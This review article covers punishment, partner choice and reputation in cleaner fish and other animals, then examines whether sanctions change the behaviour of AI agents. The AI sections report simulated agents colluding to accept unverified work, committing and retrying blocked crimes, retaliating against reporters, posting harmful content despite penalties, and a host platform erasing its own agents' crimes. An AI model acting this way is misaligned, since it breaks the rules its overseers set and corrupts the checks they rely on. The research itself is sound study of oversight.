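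Bshary and Grutter attribute this fast learning to practice. Wild cleaners often have to eat what they like less, and they get feedback from clients more than 2,000 times a day. Many primates do badly at a comparable task in which they must point at the smaller of two amounts of food to receive the larger. Cleaners can also recognise individual clients. If they couldn't, a client that chased a cleaner that bit it would improve the service for every fish at the station equally, and its own share of the benefit might not justify the effort.

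The threat of losing a client does not stop a cleaner from cheating when the gain is large enough. *The interplay between satiation and temptation* reports that well-fed cleaners fed against their preference more than hungry ones, but only when the preferred food was not very tempting. When it was very tempting, the well-fed cleaners cheated anyway. The first inequality predicts this if *G* rises while *p* and *L* stay the same.

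### Idle helpers and absent mothers

In some species, a group member may cheat by failing to work. *Neolamprologus pulcher*, a small cichlid fish from Lake Tanganyika, lives in groups in which a dominant pair does most of the breeding and subordinates help. Many helpers are unrelated to the young they care for. According to the *pay-to-stay hypothesis*, helpers work in return for being allowed to live in the territory, and breeders punish those that do not work.

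Naef and Taborsky tested this in 24 groups, each with a breeding pair and one helper (*Commodity-specific punishment for experimentally induced defection in cooperatively breeding fish*, 2020). They partly filled the breeding shelter with sand, which the fish normally dig out, and introduced an egg-eating fish, which helpers normally attack. For 12 minutes, partitions kept the helper from digging, attacking the intruder, both or neither. The helper could still interact with the breeders through a clear partition, so any later aggression was less likely to result from a disrupted relationship. The researchers then opened the partitions and filmed for another 12 minutes.

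Helpers that had been unable to dig received about 50% more aggression from the breeders in the first six minutes. Over the full 12 minutes the increase was 30%, just short of statistical significance. These helpers also made 50% more submissive displays. Helpers that had been unable to attack the intruder made up for the missed defence without receiving any extra aggression. The breeders were apparently responding to the missing work and not to the helpers' intentions, since they attacked helpers that had not chosen to be idle.

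It is less certain whether such attacks make helpers work harder. Ferrari and König (2017) recount the dispute in *No evidence for punishment in communally nursing female house mice*. Raihani and others objected that earlier studies of helpers had not shown that the targets changed their behaviour. Fischer and colleagues later reported that punishment did increase helping in this cichlid, in groups small enough for the breeders to monitor each helper. Sociable weavers, birds that share a large nest, did more building after others attacked them.

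Ferrari and König found no such enforcement in their own experiment with house mice. Females often pool their litters and nurse all the pups without telling their own apart, so a mother can gain by leaving more of the nursing to her partner. The researchers paired unrelated females, and 11 of the 25 pairs raised pups in a shared nest. They shut one female away from the nest for four hours on one day and 12 hours on another, while her partner stayed with the pups. As a control, they repeated the separations when there were no pups.

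The partner became friendlier when the absent mother returned. If the mice punished idleness, the partner should have become more aggressive, but only when there were pups. Ferrari and König suggest that a female has too much to lose by driving away a partner who shares the nursing.

Two details of the experiment limit this result. The researchers had to separate 12 of the 25 pairs for fighting before any pups were born, so they tested only the more tolerant pairs. Also, mothers in one wild population left communal litters alone for an average of 11.7 hours a day, so a 12-hour absence may not count as shirking among mice.

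### Monkeys in battle and chimpanzees robbed of food

Vervet monkeys punish members of their own group over fights with neighbouring groups. According to Raihani and Bshary, males attack females that start these fights, and females attack males that fail to join in. *Male food defence as a by-product of intersexual cooperation* reports that males are about 1.5 times larger than females. Females therefore risk injury when they punish males.

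The males' attacks discourage fighting and the females' attacks encourage it, so what counts as cheating also depends on who is punishing. Brown-headed cowbirds are an extreme case. They lay their eggs in other birds' nests and destroy the whole nest of a host that throws the cowbird's egg out. *Human and nonhuman norms* counts this as punishment, though it sustains the cowbirds' exploitation of their hosts.

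Jensen and colleagues reported in 2007 that captive chimpanzees retaliated against a chimpanzee that stole their food by putting the food out of its reach. In later tests, chimpanzees could collapse a food tray to stop a thief from eating what it had taken from another chimpanzee, but they did not. *Human and nonhuman norms* also cites evidence that chimpanzees will exert effort to watch the punishment of a human who has treated them badly.

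This retaliation counts as punishment in Clutton-Brock and Parker's sense only if thieves steal less from that victim afterwards. A chimpanzee that destroys stolen food may be angry, and its anger may have evolved because it deters theft, but the retaliation alone does not show that the anger evolved for that reason.

### Rarity, harassment and strength

Raihani and Bshary found documented punishment in only a handful of non-human species. The number is low partly because the definition is strict, and a biologist has to show that the target later treats the punisher better. But in the mouse experiment, extra aggression towards the returning mother would have been enough to suggest punishment, and there was none. In many partnerships, an animal can probably do better by leaving or by tolerating some cheating than by punishing.

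*Optimizing the social utility of judicial punishment* explains that some researchers prefer to call the known cases *harassment* because many attacks change the target's behaviour immediately, with no clear evidence of a long-term change. The wrasse experiments only partly address this concern. The female's improvement carried over to a new plate a minute later, after the chase had ended, but researchers could not detect it after half an hour. Because these fish meet several clients a minute, the effect lasts long enough to make the chase worthwhile for the male. Such a brief effect would not help an animal that met its partner only once a day.

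Punishers are also usually stronger than their targets. According to the same article, dominant animals have the most reason to invest in punishment because they control food and breeding, and so gain most from the cooperation of others. In the 2012 wrasse experiment, males averaged 8.2 cm long and females 7.0 cm. Males cheat too, but females do not punish them. In *Male Fish Punish Unruly Females* (Handwerk 2010), Bshary compares the female's position to working with the boxer Mike Tyson, who will punish his partner for cheating but is unlikely to be punished himself.

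Punishment of this kind makes the weaker partner cooperate but leaves the stronger one free to cheat. Size may decide which partner is dominant. One female in the 2012 experiment was only 0.5 cm shorter than her unfamiliar male and immediately became dominant over him. The researchers left that pair out of the analysis, so it doesn't show whether she would have punished him. The vervet females are the main exception to the rule that stronger animals punish weaker ones.

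### Punishment as competition among people

Humans punish more than any other animal, and a punisher can benefit even when the target does not reform. The punisher gains relative to the target whenever the target loses more than the punisher spends. For example, a player who spends 1 token to remove 3 from another is 1 token poorer but gains 2 tokens relative to the target. Raihani and Bshary argue that much human punishment serves this competitive purpose, because success in a local competition for status or resources depends on being ahead of one's rivals.

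In one experiment, one player could steal from another. The victim always lost the same amount, but the thief ended up poorer than the victim, equal or richer, depending on the condition. Victims punished mainly when the thief ended up richer, whereas punishment meant to deter theft should have depended on the loss. People also punish in the last round of a game, sometimes more than in earlier rounds, and when the target will never find out. In neither case can punishment improve the target's later behaviour in that game.

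People also punish players who did nothing wrong, including some who gave more than the punisher. They rarely do so in games where punishing costs both sides the same and therefore cannot change the gap. This misdirected punishment weakens deterrence. If cooperators suffer punishment with probability *f*, cheating adds only *p* − *f* to the risk, and the first inequality becomes

(*p* − *f*)*L* > *G*.

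If cheating gains 10, as before, and cheats have a 0.2 chance of being punished, the loss needed to deter them is 50. It doubles to 100 if cooperators have a 0.1 chance of being punished too. If both are equally likely to be punished, no loss is large enough. In some of the societies studied, cooperators were as likely to be punished as cheats, or almost as likely.

Many experiments have found more cooperation when punishment is possible, but this doesn't necessarily mean that punishment reforms cheats. Raihani and Bshary point out that many people cooperate if others do. In two-player games, whether a defector cooperated in the next round depended on whether the partner had just cooperated, and punishment had no additional effect once researchers accounted for this. In another experiment, the threat of punishment increased the number of free-riders, yet total contributions rose because people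 already willing to cooperate gave more. The threat seems to have reassured them that others would contribute too.

The competitive account does not explain all punishment. In one prisoner's dilemma experiment, defectors stopped punishing when it could no longer change the gap between the players, but cooperators continued. In a helping game, people invested more in punishment when future partners would hear of it, and players were more likely to help a partner known to punish. Some people therefore seem to punish to deter, or at least gain from a reputation for punishing. Two players can impose the same fine for different reasons, so an observer who sees only the fine cannot tell why a player imposed it.

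### Conditions for effective punishment

The best-supported condition for punishment to work is that the *target learns*. In the wrasse experiments, a partition prevented the chase but changed little else, and the females' behaviour no longer improved. Studies of chimpanzees have so far shown retaliation, but not that the target learns from it.

The punisher and its target *must also meet again* before the target returns to its old behaviour, and the number of these meetings is what counts. The male wrasse treat unfamiliar females more harshly than familiar ones, which indicates that a long relationship is not necessary.

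The *punisher itself must gain* from punishing. A male wrasse that punishes gets more food from the next plate. A client that chases a cleaner benefits if the cleaner remembers which fish chased it. A mouse that drove away her nursing partner would probably lose more help than she could gain by punishing her.

The *risk of retaliation must be low*. In animals, the evidence is mostly that stronger individuals punish weaker ones, and no wrasse experiment has tested a female that was dominant over her male. The human evidence is more direct. Most experiments that linked punishment to higher cooperation either shuffled the groups after each round or hid who had punished, so targets could not retaliate. The retaliation that Raihani and Bshary report was most common when targets could identify the punisher, and groups with punishment often earned less in total than groups without it.

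## Whether sanctions change what AI agents do

A sanction can change what an AI agent does only if it takes away something that affects the agent's choices (its stake) and a record of the loss reaches whatever produces the agent's next choice. A female wrasse remembers being chased at least until the next client arrives, but an AI agent retains a record of a fine only if someone has arranged for it to do so.

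### Where a sanction can leave a trace

Training can make the effect of a sanction permanent. The pricing algorithms that Calvano and colleagues simulated in 2020, which answered undercutting with temporary price wars, learned through reinforcement learning. In this method a program tries actions and adjusts its later choices to the rewards that follow. Each algorithm keeps an estimate of the long-run profit from each price it could set, and after every round it moves the estimate a little towards the result:

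new estimate = old estimate + 0.1 × (result − old estimate).

Suppose a pricing algorithm has a learning rate of 0.1, meaning that each new result moves its estimate a tenth of the way toward that result. It values undercutting at 50 and keeping the high price at 45, so it undercuts. A price war follows, and the result is 30. The estimate for undercutting falls to 48, then to 46.2 after a second price war and 44.6 after a third. That is below the 45 for keeping the high price, so the algorithm stops undercutting.

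Anagnou and Salge count a loss as punishment only if the agent treats it as negative feedback and adapts to avoid it. The price wars meet this condition because the algorithms maximise profit, and every loss changes the values they use to choose the next price. But what they learn can be specific to one rival. Cahyono (2026), in *Sticky Collusion*, notes that collusion between such algorithms breaks down when one of them faces a new rival, because each has fitted its strategy to the rival it trained with.

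The weights of most agents built on language models stay fixed while they work, so a fine can affect the next choice only as text in the context or in stored memory, and a restart can erase both. How the agent responds to that text depends on its training and on the goal in its prompt.

Models can change their behavior when they are told how other players have acted. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) had GPT-4o and o1, an early reasoning model that works through a problem before answering, play ten rounds of a public goods game together. In groups with two of each model, GPT-4o cooperated 95% of the time at first and o1 about 20%. GPT-4o then cooperated less and o1 more, and the groups' cooperation rate ended below 50%. Players could not fine each other, so these games show only that the models respond to what others have done.

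### An offender that fines did not stop

Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026), in *Guardrails Between Agents*, tested sanctions in a simulated town of ten agents, all running on one Grok model. They rebuilt an earlier simulation, Emergence World, and chose Grok because a Grok population had been the most violent in it. Each agent took one turn per game hour. It could move, talk, work or vote. It could also punch, intimidate or steal from another agent, or set fire to a building. Intimidating someone earned 80 points of Influence, a score that set an agent's pay for work. A victim or witness could report the crime, and the offender lost 210 points if the report was proven.

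The main test of sanctions compared two kinds of proof, with five runs of two game days for each. In one, a genuine report succeeded with a probability taken from Australian police figures, such as 48.6% for intimidation. In the other, a signed record of every action proved every genuine report.

One agent, called Anchor, committed 233 of the 272 crimes and received 54 of the 57 sanctions. Sanctioned agents offended again after a median of one game hour, or one turn. Eight sanctions were followed by no further crime, but seven of those came in the last two hours of a run, when there was little time left to offend again. Offenders also committed 32 crimes against agents that had reported them, so enforcement carried a risk of retaliation.

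Anchor's profile included an instruction to "manufacture productive conflict" through "physical confrontations", and in its written reasoning it treated reports against it as more conflict. The sanction took away Influence, which may not have affected Anchor's behavior. When the researchers switched off the effects of Influence in an earlier experiment in the same town, crime fell in three pairs of runs and rose in three.

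An act of intimidation also gained an agent 80 points, more than it could expect to lose. Victims and witnesses reported about a third of crimes, so the expected loss was about 0.33 × 210 = 69 points with the signed record and 34 with ordinary proof. An agent that cared only about Influence would therefore have continued too. The fine would have had to exceed about 240 points with the signed record, or 500 without it, to outweigh the gain.

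The other nine agents had no such profile, and they behaved differently. The earlier experiment included a condition with no enforcement, and its totals over five runs of three game days were as follows:

| Enforcement | Crimes by Anchor | Crimes by the other nine |
|---|---|---|
| None | 152 | 39 |
| Ordinary proof | 249 | 18 |
| Signed record | 251 | 9 |

Agents in this experiment could report crimes only at the police station, and only 28 reports led to a sanction. The other nine agents therefore had little experience of being fined. But they had read in their prompts that the town enforced its rules and, in runs with the signed record, that every reported crime would be proven. This announcement probably restrained them more than the fines did. Hyland-Wood and colleagues cite a similar result from *Law in Silico*, in which agents making single decisions committed fewer simulated crimes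 when they believed the punishment was more severe. The town's crime totals are weak evidence, because they ranged from 2 to 123 between runs with identical rules.

Blocking crimes outright was more reliable. In eight runs, software checked each action before it took effect and blocked all 124 attempted crimes. Anchor made 109 of those attempts, continuing even though none succeeded. When the rules allowed a limited number of each crime, agents in one run used up their allowance of intimidation and moved on to punching. Like a honeybee colony's control over larval food, such a check removes the ability to cheat without reducing the motive. All three researchers helped design the rule system that did the blocking, though they registered their hypotheses in advance and published every run.

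### Harmful posts after a penalty

In *MemeEconomy*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) gave agents a reason to post harmful content and a penalty for doing so. In each round, an agent read about a real event and chose a meme and an online community to post it in. It earned "karma", a score modelled on upvotes. Agents were warned in the prompt that edgy or offensive memes had a 30% chance of removal and that removal would reduce their karma. In a tournament between ten models, agents picked a harmful meme in 63.3% of rounds after a removal and 34.5% of rounds after a round without a removal. Sakib and colleagues conclude that removal does not deter agents from posting harmful memes.

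The gap could arise even if removals had no effect. Harmful posts are more likely to be removed, and models picked harmful memes between 21.7% and 91.7% of the time, so the rounds after a removal contain more choices by the models that pick harmful memes most often. If each model always picked harmful memes at its own average rate, a rough estimate from the published averages is that about 50% of picks would be harmful after a removal and 45% after a clean round. Differences between models would then account for about 5 of the 29 points.

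That leaves most of the gap unexplained, but does not show that removals encourage harm. An agent may go through spells of harmful posting, which would make both a removal and another harmful pick more likely. The averages also do not quite fit the two headline figures, which imply that the models picked harmful memes about 40% of the time, whereas the average across the ten models was 46%.

A better test changed only the announced risk. When the risk increased from 30% to 50%, the share of harmful picks rose from 30.3% to 36.4% in a neutral setting and from 40.4% to 42.6% when agents were under pressure to survive. Neither change was statistically distinguishable from zero, but the test would have detected a large deterrent effect. In another comparison, cutting the risk from 30% to 20% raised harmful picks by 8 to 17 percentage points under pressure and hardly changed them otherwise. Agents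 under pressure therefore responded somewhat to the risk, at least between 20% and 30%.

Unlike crime in the simulated town, harmful posting already lost money. Let *b* be a meme's base score and *q* the chance of removal. In its ideal community, a post earns 6*b* if it stays up and loses 4*b* if moderators remove it, so a harmful post is worth

(1 − *q*) × 6*b* − *q* × 4*b* = 6*b* − 10*bq*

on average. At *q* = 0.3 that is 3*b*, half the value of a harmless meme with the same base score. Harmful memes had somewhat higher base scores, but the best harmless option was still worth more in all 98 events. The agents could not see these scores. They seem to have assumed that edgy content pays, and the announced penalty did not correct them. "Harmful" is also a broad label here: when the researchers sorted 380 such picks by hand, they judged 228 to be merely edgy.

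The agents did respond to one threat. In a separate experiment with three models, a rule that would eliminate any agent with too little karma raised harmful picks from 29.6% to 38.8%, even when worded calmly. Threatening language without such a rule and an instruction to pursue karma aggressively each made no clear difference. By the behavioural definition, these agents had a stake in staying in the game. The elimination rule made behaviour worse because it punished low scores. A rule that eliminated agents for harmful posts might have worked better, but Sakib and colleagues did not test one.

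### Fines in public goods games

*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) cites experiments with people in which the chance to fine free-riders in a public goods game raised final-round contributions from 3.0 to 15.2 tokens out of 20. Teo ran the same four-player game with six sizes of Qwen 2.5, a family of open-weight models from 2024. After each round, a player could spend 1 token to remove 3 from another. Adding this stage lowered final-round contributions for every model size, by between 0.25 and 2.32 tokens.

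Part of the reason is that agents of three model sizes tended to fine the players who contributed most, which gives nobody a reason to contribute more. The largest model instead fined low contributors more heavily, but its contributions still fell from 8.0 to 7.5 tokens. Some fines may not have been recorded, because the software treated any answer it could not read as a decision not to punish.

Teo's broader explanation is that the models settle on a response to the type of game and keep to it, so a fine in round three does little to change what they give. Teo compares this to a "level-k" player, who reasons a fixed number of steps about what others will do. Human players revise their expectations as the game goes on, and without fines their contributions fall. The Qwen agents' contributions mostly stayed flat or rose over the rounds, and telling the largest model that a round was the last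 hardly changed what it gave.

*Corrupted by Reasoning* reports higher contributions in a different version of the game. Seven copies of one model played 15 rounds, and in each round every agent chose between a group with sanctions and a group without. Members of the first group received 20 extra tokens that they could spend on rewards (1 token gives 1) or fines (1 token removes 3). Each agent could see its own decisions and results from the previous five rounds. Some of the results were:

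| Player | Average contribution (of 20) | Chose the sanctioning group | Fines per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.71 | 99.6% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o | 13.71 | 97.5% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, medium setting | 11.07 | 100% | 0.71 |
| o1-mini | 5.39 | 28% | 0.60 |
| People, in an earlier study | 18.3 | 92.9% | 1.66 |

The human figure for choosing the sanctioning group comes from the final rounds. Llama contributed 94% of its tokens, slightly more than people did, while the reasoning models contributed between 27% and 63%. But fines are an unlikely explanation for Llama's cooperation, since it gave about 17 rewards for every fine. Agents also chose their own group, so a model inclined to contribute may have preferred the group with sanctions. The possibility of sanctions was not enough to produce high contributions, since the medium version of o3-mini joined the sanctioning group in every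 round, used fines far more often than Llama, and kept contributing about half its tokens.

These models all date from 2024 or early 2025, and they differ too much from one another to assume that current models would behave like any one of them.

### Penalties and memory in newer models

Cahyono tested sanctions on three models from 2026, in pairs that had already learned to break a rule together. In each episode, two agents each checked a piece of code, then voted on whether to accept the other's work. The rule allowed an agent to accept only after reading the other's complete log. Logs ran to at least 2,000 characters but messages were limited to 200, so the agents couldn't share complete logs and the rule required them to reject. But a correct judgement of the other's work earned 10 points, so accepting usually earned more points than rejecting.

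Cahyono called an episode collusive when both agents accepted. Once a pair had colluded twice, he saved its history and resumed it several times, changing one thing each time. This design avoids the main weakness of the tournament comparison, because every pair serves as its own control. With 15 pairs for each model, the shares of later episodes that were collusive were:

| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
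|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Penalty of 10 points, unexplained | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| Same penalty, with an audit message | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Reward stops, and agents are told | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Reward stops, and both memories are wiped | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The unexplained penalty made no statistically significant difference in any model. It was only large enough to cancel the gain from accepting correct work, since an agent that accepted it earned 10 points and lost 10, while one that rejected it earned nothing. A larger penalty might have had more effect.

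The audit message took away no further points but specified which rule the agents had broken. GPT-6-Luna then colluded less in all 15 pairs, while the other two models mostly continued colluding. For GPT-6-Luna, at least, a sanction worked much better with an explanation. An explanation is easy to add to a sanction on an AI agent, whereas a client fish cannot explain why it is chasing the cleaner that bit it.

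Wiping both memories ended collusion completely once the reward had stopped. Deleting only part of the memory, such as the agents' private notes or the reasons they had given for their votes, usually did not stop it. The exception was GPT-6-Luna, which stopped colluding when it lost the record of its past messages. If the reward continued, however, pairs with wiped memories resumed colluding in 12% of episodes for GPT-6-Luna, 16% for Gemini and 79% for DeepSeek.

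An agent would have to keep any lesson from a sanction in the same memory, so an operator who restarts it to remove a bad habit also removes whatever it has learned from being fined. Even without a restart, the agent may lose the lesson when older text drops out of its context. In Cahyono's small trial with GPT-6-Luna, agents remembered only their most recent episodes, and collusion lasted only while the rewarded episodes stayed in memory. A record of fines might disappear in the same way, though Cahyono did not test this.

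Cahyono found that replacing one agent in a colluding pair with a fresh copy was less effective at stopping collusion than wiping both agents' memories. Without a reward, the new agent never accepted unverified work, but its experienced partner still did so in 56% to 99% of votes. When the reward continued, collusion returned within five episodes in half of the GPT-6-Luna runs, compared with 2 of 15 when both agents were new.

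The most effective change, which involved no penalty, was telling the agents that complete logs could now be sent. Cahyono did this and gave one of the agents faulty work to present. Agents that had been colluding read the logs and accepted the faulty work in only 2 of 135 cases. They had broken the rule earlier partly because no agent could follow it and still do the job, so these pairs are a poor model for an agent that cheats when it could comply.

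### Apology without a change in conduct

A language model can easily produce an apology after a sanction, because its training data contain many. The apology adds text to the context, but it matters only if later choices change. None of these experiments counted apologies, but *MemeEconomy* recorded similar statements. Before each choice, agents assessed the event and the memes in writing, and Sakib and colleagues searched these assessments for words about harm or risk.

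Under ordinary conditions, four of the ten models mentioned a concern about harm every time they picked a harmful meme. Under pressure to survive, GPT-5.1 made more harmful picks (61%, up from 39%) and mentioned the concern in only 43% of them. In another test, where the agents advised a client instead of playing for themselves, they mentioned harm more often, by 12.6 percentage points on average, but their harmful picks also rose by 9.1 points. What the agents wrote about harm predicted their choices poorly. The measure of concern is crude, since it counts words such as "edgy" and "risk", and it agreed only moderately with the judgement of other language models.

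An apology is therefore weak evidence that a sanction has worked. Researchers could get better evidence by giving the agent another chance to cheat and comparing its choice with that of an unsanctioned copy. Repeating the comparison after a restart would show whether any effect lasted.

### Sanctions on the operator

An operator remembers a fine even if its agent does not, usually has money to lose, and can change the agent's instructions. Anchor's operator could probably have prevented most of Anchor's crimes by deleting the request for conflict from the agent's profile, and liability would have given the operator a reason to do so. Hyland-Wood and colleagues argue that although fear of punishment did not restrain the agent that did most of the harm, courts, contracts, liability and regulation still apply to the organisations that run agents.

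Fining the operator also makes larger penalties possible. A lone free-rider in the four-player public goods game gains 6 tokens by free-riding and has only 22 to lose. If the chance of being caught is one in ten, deterring it takes a fine of more than 60 tokens, which only the operator could pay. An operator could also put down a deposit. Cahyono cites an experiment in which agents colluded less when they forfeited a deposit if caught.

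Somebody still has to establish what happened, and the operator may control the evidence. Hyland-Wood and colleagues divided their town's agents among three organisations and let one organisation host the platform, keep the only log and judge all reports. When the host was honest, no crimes occurred. The researchers then programmed it to exempt its own agents, erase their crimes and accuse other agents falsely. One of the host's agents, Anchor, committed 71 crimes. The host upheld none of the 42 complaints about those crimes, but it upheld all 55 of its own false accusations, each of which led to a sanction against an innocent agent.

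The other organisations' agents did not adapt. They filed more complaints on the second day than on the first, although none had succeeded, and nobody proposed removing any of the host's agents. Fining those agents would not have helped, because the cheating was in the host's software. When each organisation kept its own copy of the signed record and had to approve the others' actions, the same tricks produced no crimes and no false convictions. This was largely due to the design, because the host no longer had a say in approving its own agents' actions.

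Even with good evidence, the operator is not always the right one to sanction. Moltbook's own instructions caused a flood of posts. Fining the agents' operators for it would have punished people who had changed nothing, and would not have stopped the platform from doing it again.

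## Partner choice and reputation in cleaner fish

When a cleaner bites a client fish, the client can chase the cleaner or swim to another cleaning station. Other clients that saw the bite can also avoid the cleaner. Avoidance is less risky than punishment because nobody has to fight, but it deters cheating only if clients have somewhere else to go and cleaners lose food when clients leave.

### The cleaning market

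Cleaner wrasse work from territories of a few cubic metres, often beside a cave or a large coral head that clients can find again. Each cleaner eats more than 1,200 parasites a day, mostly the larvae of small crustaceans, as Pinto (2015) reports in *Adjustments of levels of cooperation in cleaner wrasse Labroides dimidiatus*. Clients generally visit 5 to 30 times a day, and some visit more than 100 times. The visits benefit clients, since those without access to a cleaner have more stress hormone in their blood and are in poorer condition.

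Cleaners would still rather eat mucus. When researchers anaesthetised clients to stop them reacting, cleaners readily ate their mucus. A client that is awake often twitches when a cleaner bites it, and researchers count these *jolts* to measure cheating.

Bshary and Noë treat this trade as a *biological market*, in which an animal's choice of partners affects how the gains from cooperation are divided. Clients differ in the choices they have:

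| Client | What it can do to a cleaner | How cleaners usually treat it |
|---|---|---|
| Predator | Eat it | Very few bites, much stroking with the fins |
| Visitor, with several stations in its range | Leave for another station | Served before residents |
| Resident, with one station in its range | Chase it | Often kept waiting |

A predatory client could eat the cleaner, which would then have no chance to retaliate. Pinto suggests that cleaners protect themselves by serving predators so well that a predator gains more from keeping the cleaner alive than from eating it. But about 85% of client species are harmless to cleaners, so in most encounters only the cleaner can cheat, and the usual prisoner's dilemma does not describe this trade.

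Visitors leave when a cleaner bites them, which deters biting much as being chased does. They also leave if a cleaner doesn't serve them promptly, whereas residents wait. When a visitor and a resident are both waiting, the cleaner can therefore serve the visitor first without losing the resident.

### How clients judge a cleaner by watching it

A client that learns about cleaners only through its own visits has to risk a bite from each one. It can avoid some of those bites by watching how a cleaner treats other clients, which biologists call *image scoring*. Clients arriving at a station almost always invite inspection if they have just seen an interaction end peacefully. They do so less often if they saw no interaction, and least often if they saw a conflict.

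These field observations did not show whether clients were responding to the cleaner's behaviour or to something else about the station. Bshary and Grutter (2006), in *Image scoring and cooperation in a cleaner fish mutualism*, tested this in an aquarium with three compartments. A client in the middle compartment could see through one-way mirrors into the other two, which each held a cleaner and a model client. One model had mashed prawn on it, and its cleaner fed there for an average of 250 seconds in ten minutes. The other model was bare, and its cleaner spent an average of 20 seconds with it. To control for the presence of food, the researchers dropped the same amount of prawn into the second cleaner's compartment, where it sank and the cleaner ignored it.

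Clients spent significantly more than half of their time near the cleaner that was feeding from its model. Bshary and Grutter got the same result in two consecutive years, with 14 clients each time. However, the other cleaner had not cheated anyone. *The Origin of Social Evaluation, Social Eavesdropping, Reputation Formation, Image Scoring*, a review of such tests in primates, dogs and fish, points out that clients may have been avoiding a stranger that might bite, rather than seeking out a cleaner they had seen behave well.

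The models could not jolt or flee either, so clients never saw a cleaner cheat. Pinto and three colleagues repeated the test with live clients in an experiment first published in 2011. Each bystander had a cleaner on either side, one with a client that had parasites and the other with a client whose parasites the researchers had removed with a freshwater bath and a paintbrush. There were ten cleaner-client pairs of each kind, and two bystanders watched each pair.

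This time bystanders spent *less* time near a cleaner the longer it inspected its parasitised client (correlation −0.88), probably because longer inspections included more jolts. Time spent near the cleaner also fell as the number of jolts rose (−0.74), but it did not correlate with jolts per 100 seconds (−0.17), which is a better measure of how honest the cleaner was. These correlations are based on only ten data points.

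Counting jolts can mislead a bystander. Suppose one cleaner works for 400 seconds and causes eight jolts, while another works for 50 seconds and causes three. The second bites three times as often per second, but a client that counts jolts will prefer it. Pinto and colleagues argue that counting jolts makes sense on a reef, where bystanders usually see only the end of an inspection. They can tell whether a conflict occurred but cannot work out a rate.

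### How cleaners behave when clients are watching

If clients choose cleaners by watching them, cleaners should bite less when other clients are watching. Bshary and Grutter tested this, again using plates in place of clients. Each plate held two pieces of fish flake and two of prawn, which cleaners prefer. They had already trained 24 cleaners to expect a plate to disappear when they ate prawn from it. Each cleaner then had 20 trials with two plates at once. For 12 of the cleaners, eating prawn from one plate made both disappear, as if the second plate were a client that had seen the bite and left. For the other 12, only the plate they had eaten from disappeared.

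With a watching plate, a cleaner does best by eating the two flakes on the first plate, leaving the prawn, and moving to the second plate for two flakes and a piece of prawn. It gets five items this way, compared with three if it eats the first plate's prawn after the flakes. Without a watching plate, the cleaner gains nothing by leaving the prawn, because the second plate stays either way.

All 12 cleaners that could gain access to a second plate by leaving the first plate's prawn alone did so in some trials, with a median of 7 out of 20. The median for the other group was 1.5. The cleaners had therefore learned to feed against their preference when it gave them access to a second plate, but they still ate the prawn in most trials.

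Pinto raises the objection that the cleaners may simply have solved a feeding puzzle that many animals could learn. The 2011 study therefore included a second experiment with real fish. Fifteen new pairs of cleaners and clients each spent ten minutes beside a visible bystander and ten minutes beside an empty compartment. Cleaners spent about the same amount of time with their clients in both conditions, but clients jolted less often when a bystander was present (*p* = 0.006). A smaller share of the cleaners' mouth contacts caused a jolt (*p* = 0.034), so the cleaners were feeding more honestly, not just less.

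The change was immediate, which rules out learning during the experiment. The cleaners could have learned it earlier on the reef.

### The basic rule of indirect reciprocity

Theorists first studied reputation in a different setting, where individuals help others who may never help them back. In *indirect reciprocity*, third parties help an individual because they know it has helped others. Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund modelled this in 1998 and derived a simple condition under which helping brings the helper a net benefit.

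Suppose that players meet at random, never meet the same partner twice, and are equally often in a position to give help and to need it. Helping costs the giver *c* and benefits the receiver by *b*. Everyone helps except when they know that the partner refuses to help others, and they know a partner's reputation with probability *q*. Over one turn in each role, a helper gains *b* − *c*. A player that never helps pays nothing but receives help only from players that do not know its record, so it gains (1 − *q*)*b* on average. Helping does better if

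*b* − *c* > (1 − *q*)*b*, which simplifies to *q* > *c*/*b*.

If a helper loses 2 and the receiver gains 10, helping does better than refusing only when players know each other's reputation more than 20% of the time (*q* > 0.2). A helper gains 8 per pair of turns. A player that never helps gains 9 at *q* = 0.1, but only 5 at *q* = 0.5. The condition has the same form as Hamilton's rule, with the chance of knowing a reputation in place of relatedness.

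A player who refuses to help a known cheat also looks unhelpful. Leimar and Hammerstein proposed in 2001 that a justified refusal should not harm a player's standing. But according to Pinto, experiments suggest that people mostly use the simpler score, which counts every refusal against a player.

Cleaner fish avoid this problem because a client picks an honest cleaner to get its own parasites removed, not to do the cleaner a favour. Only the cleaner has a reputation, since most clients could not cheat it. Clients decide on the spot, so they do not need to remember what they saw. Biologists call this simpler arrangement *indirect pseudoreciprocity* or *social prestige*, and Pinto notes that they have found full indirect reciprocity only in humans.

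For a cleaner, the calculation depends on the bystander. Let *c* now stand for what the cleaner gives up by not biting its current client, *v* for the value of feeding on the bystander, and *d* for how much good behaviour raises the chance that the bystander will accept inspection. Restraint pays when

*dv* > *c*.

In the plate experiment, *c* was one piece of prawn and *v* was two flakes and a piece of prawn. When a second plate stood in for a bystander, *d* was 1, because that plate stayed only if the cleaner left the first plate's prawn alone. In the control group, *d* was 0.

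### Cleaners that exploit their reputation

If clients trust a cleaner because they have seen it serve another client well, the cleaner can serve one client well in order to bite another. Bshary described this in 2002 after watching cleaners in the Egyptian Red Sea. He screened 47 adults for ten minutes each and classed five as "biting" cleaners. Clients jolted about five times as often with these five as with ordinary cleaners, and also avoided them more often.

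The biting cleaners, however, bit small residents no more than other cleaners did, and in about half of these interactions they only stroked the client's back with their fins. A cleaner cannot feed while stroking, because its mouth points away from the client. Cleaners normally stroke clients to calm them or to make up after a bite. Here, the stroking seemed to attract larger clients, which the cleaner then bit.

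The order of events supports this interpretation, though the evidence comes from only five fish. After an interaction that consisted only of stroking, the next one ended with a jolt 70% of the time, compared with an expected 55%. If the cleaners had been stroking small fish as a misdirected apology for biting large ones, stroking should have followed bites more often than expected, but it did not.

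Biting seems to be a temporary state, seen mostly in females during the spawning season, when they need more energy. In *Reputation management promotes strategic adjustment of service quality in cleaner wrasse*, Binning, Rey and colleagues (2017) imitated this need by injecting cleaners with cortisol, a stress hormone, and compared them with cleaners injected with salt water. The researchers worked at two sites near Lizard Island, on the Great Barrier Reef. One site had 1.8 cleaners and 158 clients per 100 square metres, and the other had 0.5 cleaners and 53 clients.

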